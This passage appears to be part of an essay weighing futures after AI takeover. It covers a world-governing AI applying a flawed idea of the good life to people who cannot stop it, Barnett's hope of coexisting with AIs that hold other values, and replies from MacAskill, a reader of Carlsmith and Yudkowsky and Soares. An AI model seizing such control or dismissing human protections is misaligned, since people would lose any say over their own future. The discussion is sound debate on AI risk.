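People the ruler leaves alone are therefore the least exposed to its small mistakes, because it is not trying to improve their lives. But if its idea of a good life is slightly wrong, it may apply that idea very thoroughly to the people it cares for, and they cannot stop it.

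How much losing most of the future matters depends on what people want. Someone who wants a farm, good friends and grandchildren could have them all on Earth, but a person who wants as many people as possible to flourish would lose almost all of what they want. If every star in our galaxy could support as many people as the Sun, humanity confined to one star would be at most a hundred-billionth of its possible size. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that preventing extinction and AI takeover is not enough, because a future in which people survive could still fall far short of what was possible.

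### Living among beings who want other things

Barnett is much less troubled by a future full of beings with other values. He points out that an AI might do what people want because it shares their values or because it gains from working with them. Only the first requires developers to copy human values almost perfectly. The AIs he imagines, which take jobs and spend their wages as they like, would only have to find the work worth their while.

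Barnett hopes for a future in which AIs have grown up with human laws and customs, and robbing people is as unpopular among them as robbing the elderly is today, even though few old people could defend themselves by force. He would be pleased if AIs also shared people's preferences, but he thinks people could do well even if beings who did not share them ended up with most of the universe.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended a similar view by comparing the addition of AIs to population growth. Every baby grows up with values at least slightly different from yours, and every birth reduces your share of the world's power. If that were enough to make you worse off, you should wish that the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader doubted that a smaller population would be better, even from a selfish point of view, and thought that adding billions of AIs might not make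 people worse off either. But the reader accepted that people could expect poor treatment if every powerful being were completely indifferent to them, and that things could go very badly if AIs were warlike or united against humans.

This is a good reply to the claim that a smaller share must mean a worse life, since a thousandth of a very rich world could be worth more than all of a poor one. It is less reassuring about a single ruler, because a ruler, unlike a newborn baby, would have the final say over everyone else.

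In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe their values as broad and cosmopolitan, so their disagreement with Barnett does not come from caring only about humans. They would welcome a future in which many kinds of beings got what they wanted, but they do not expect AIs to create one.

Barnett's comparison with the elderly also depends on protections that a ruler could remove. Pensioners can vote and go to court, and many have younger relatives who would be furious if someone robbed them. Under a world-governing AI, people could live as comfortably on their savings, perhaps for much longer, but only if the AI's values gave it a lasting reason to let them.
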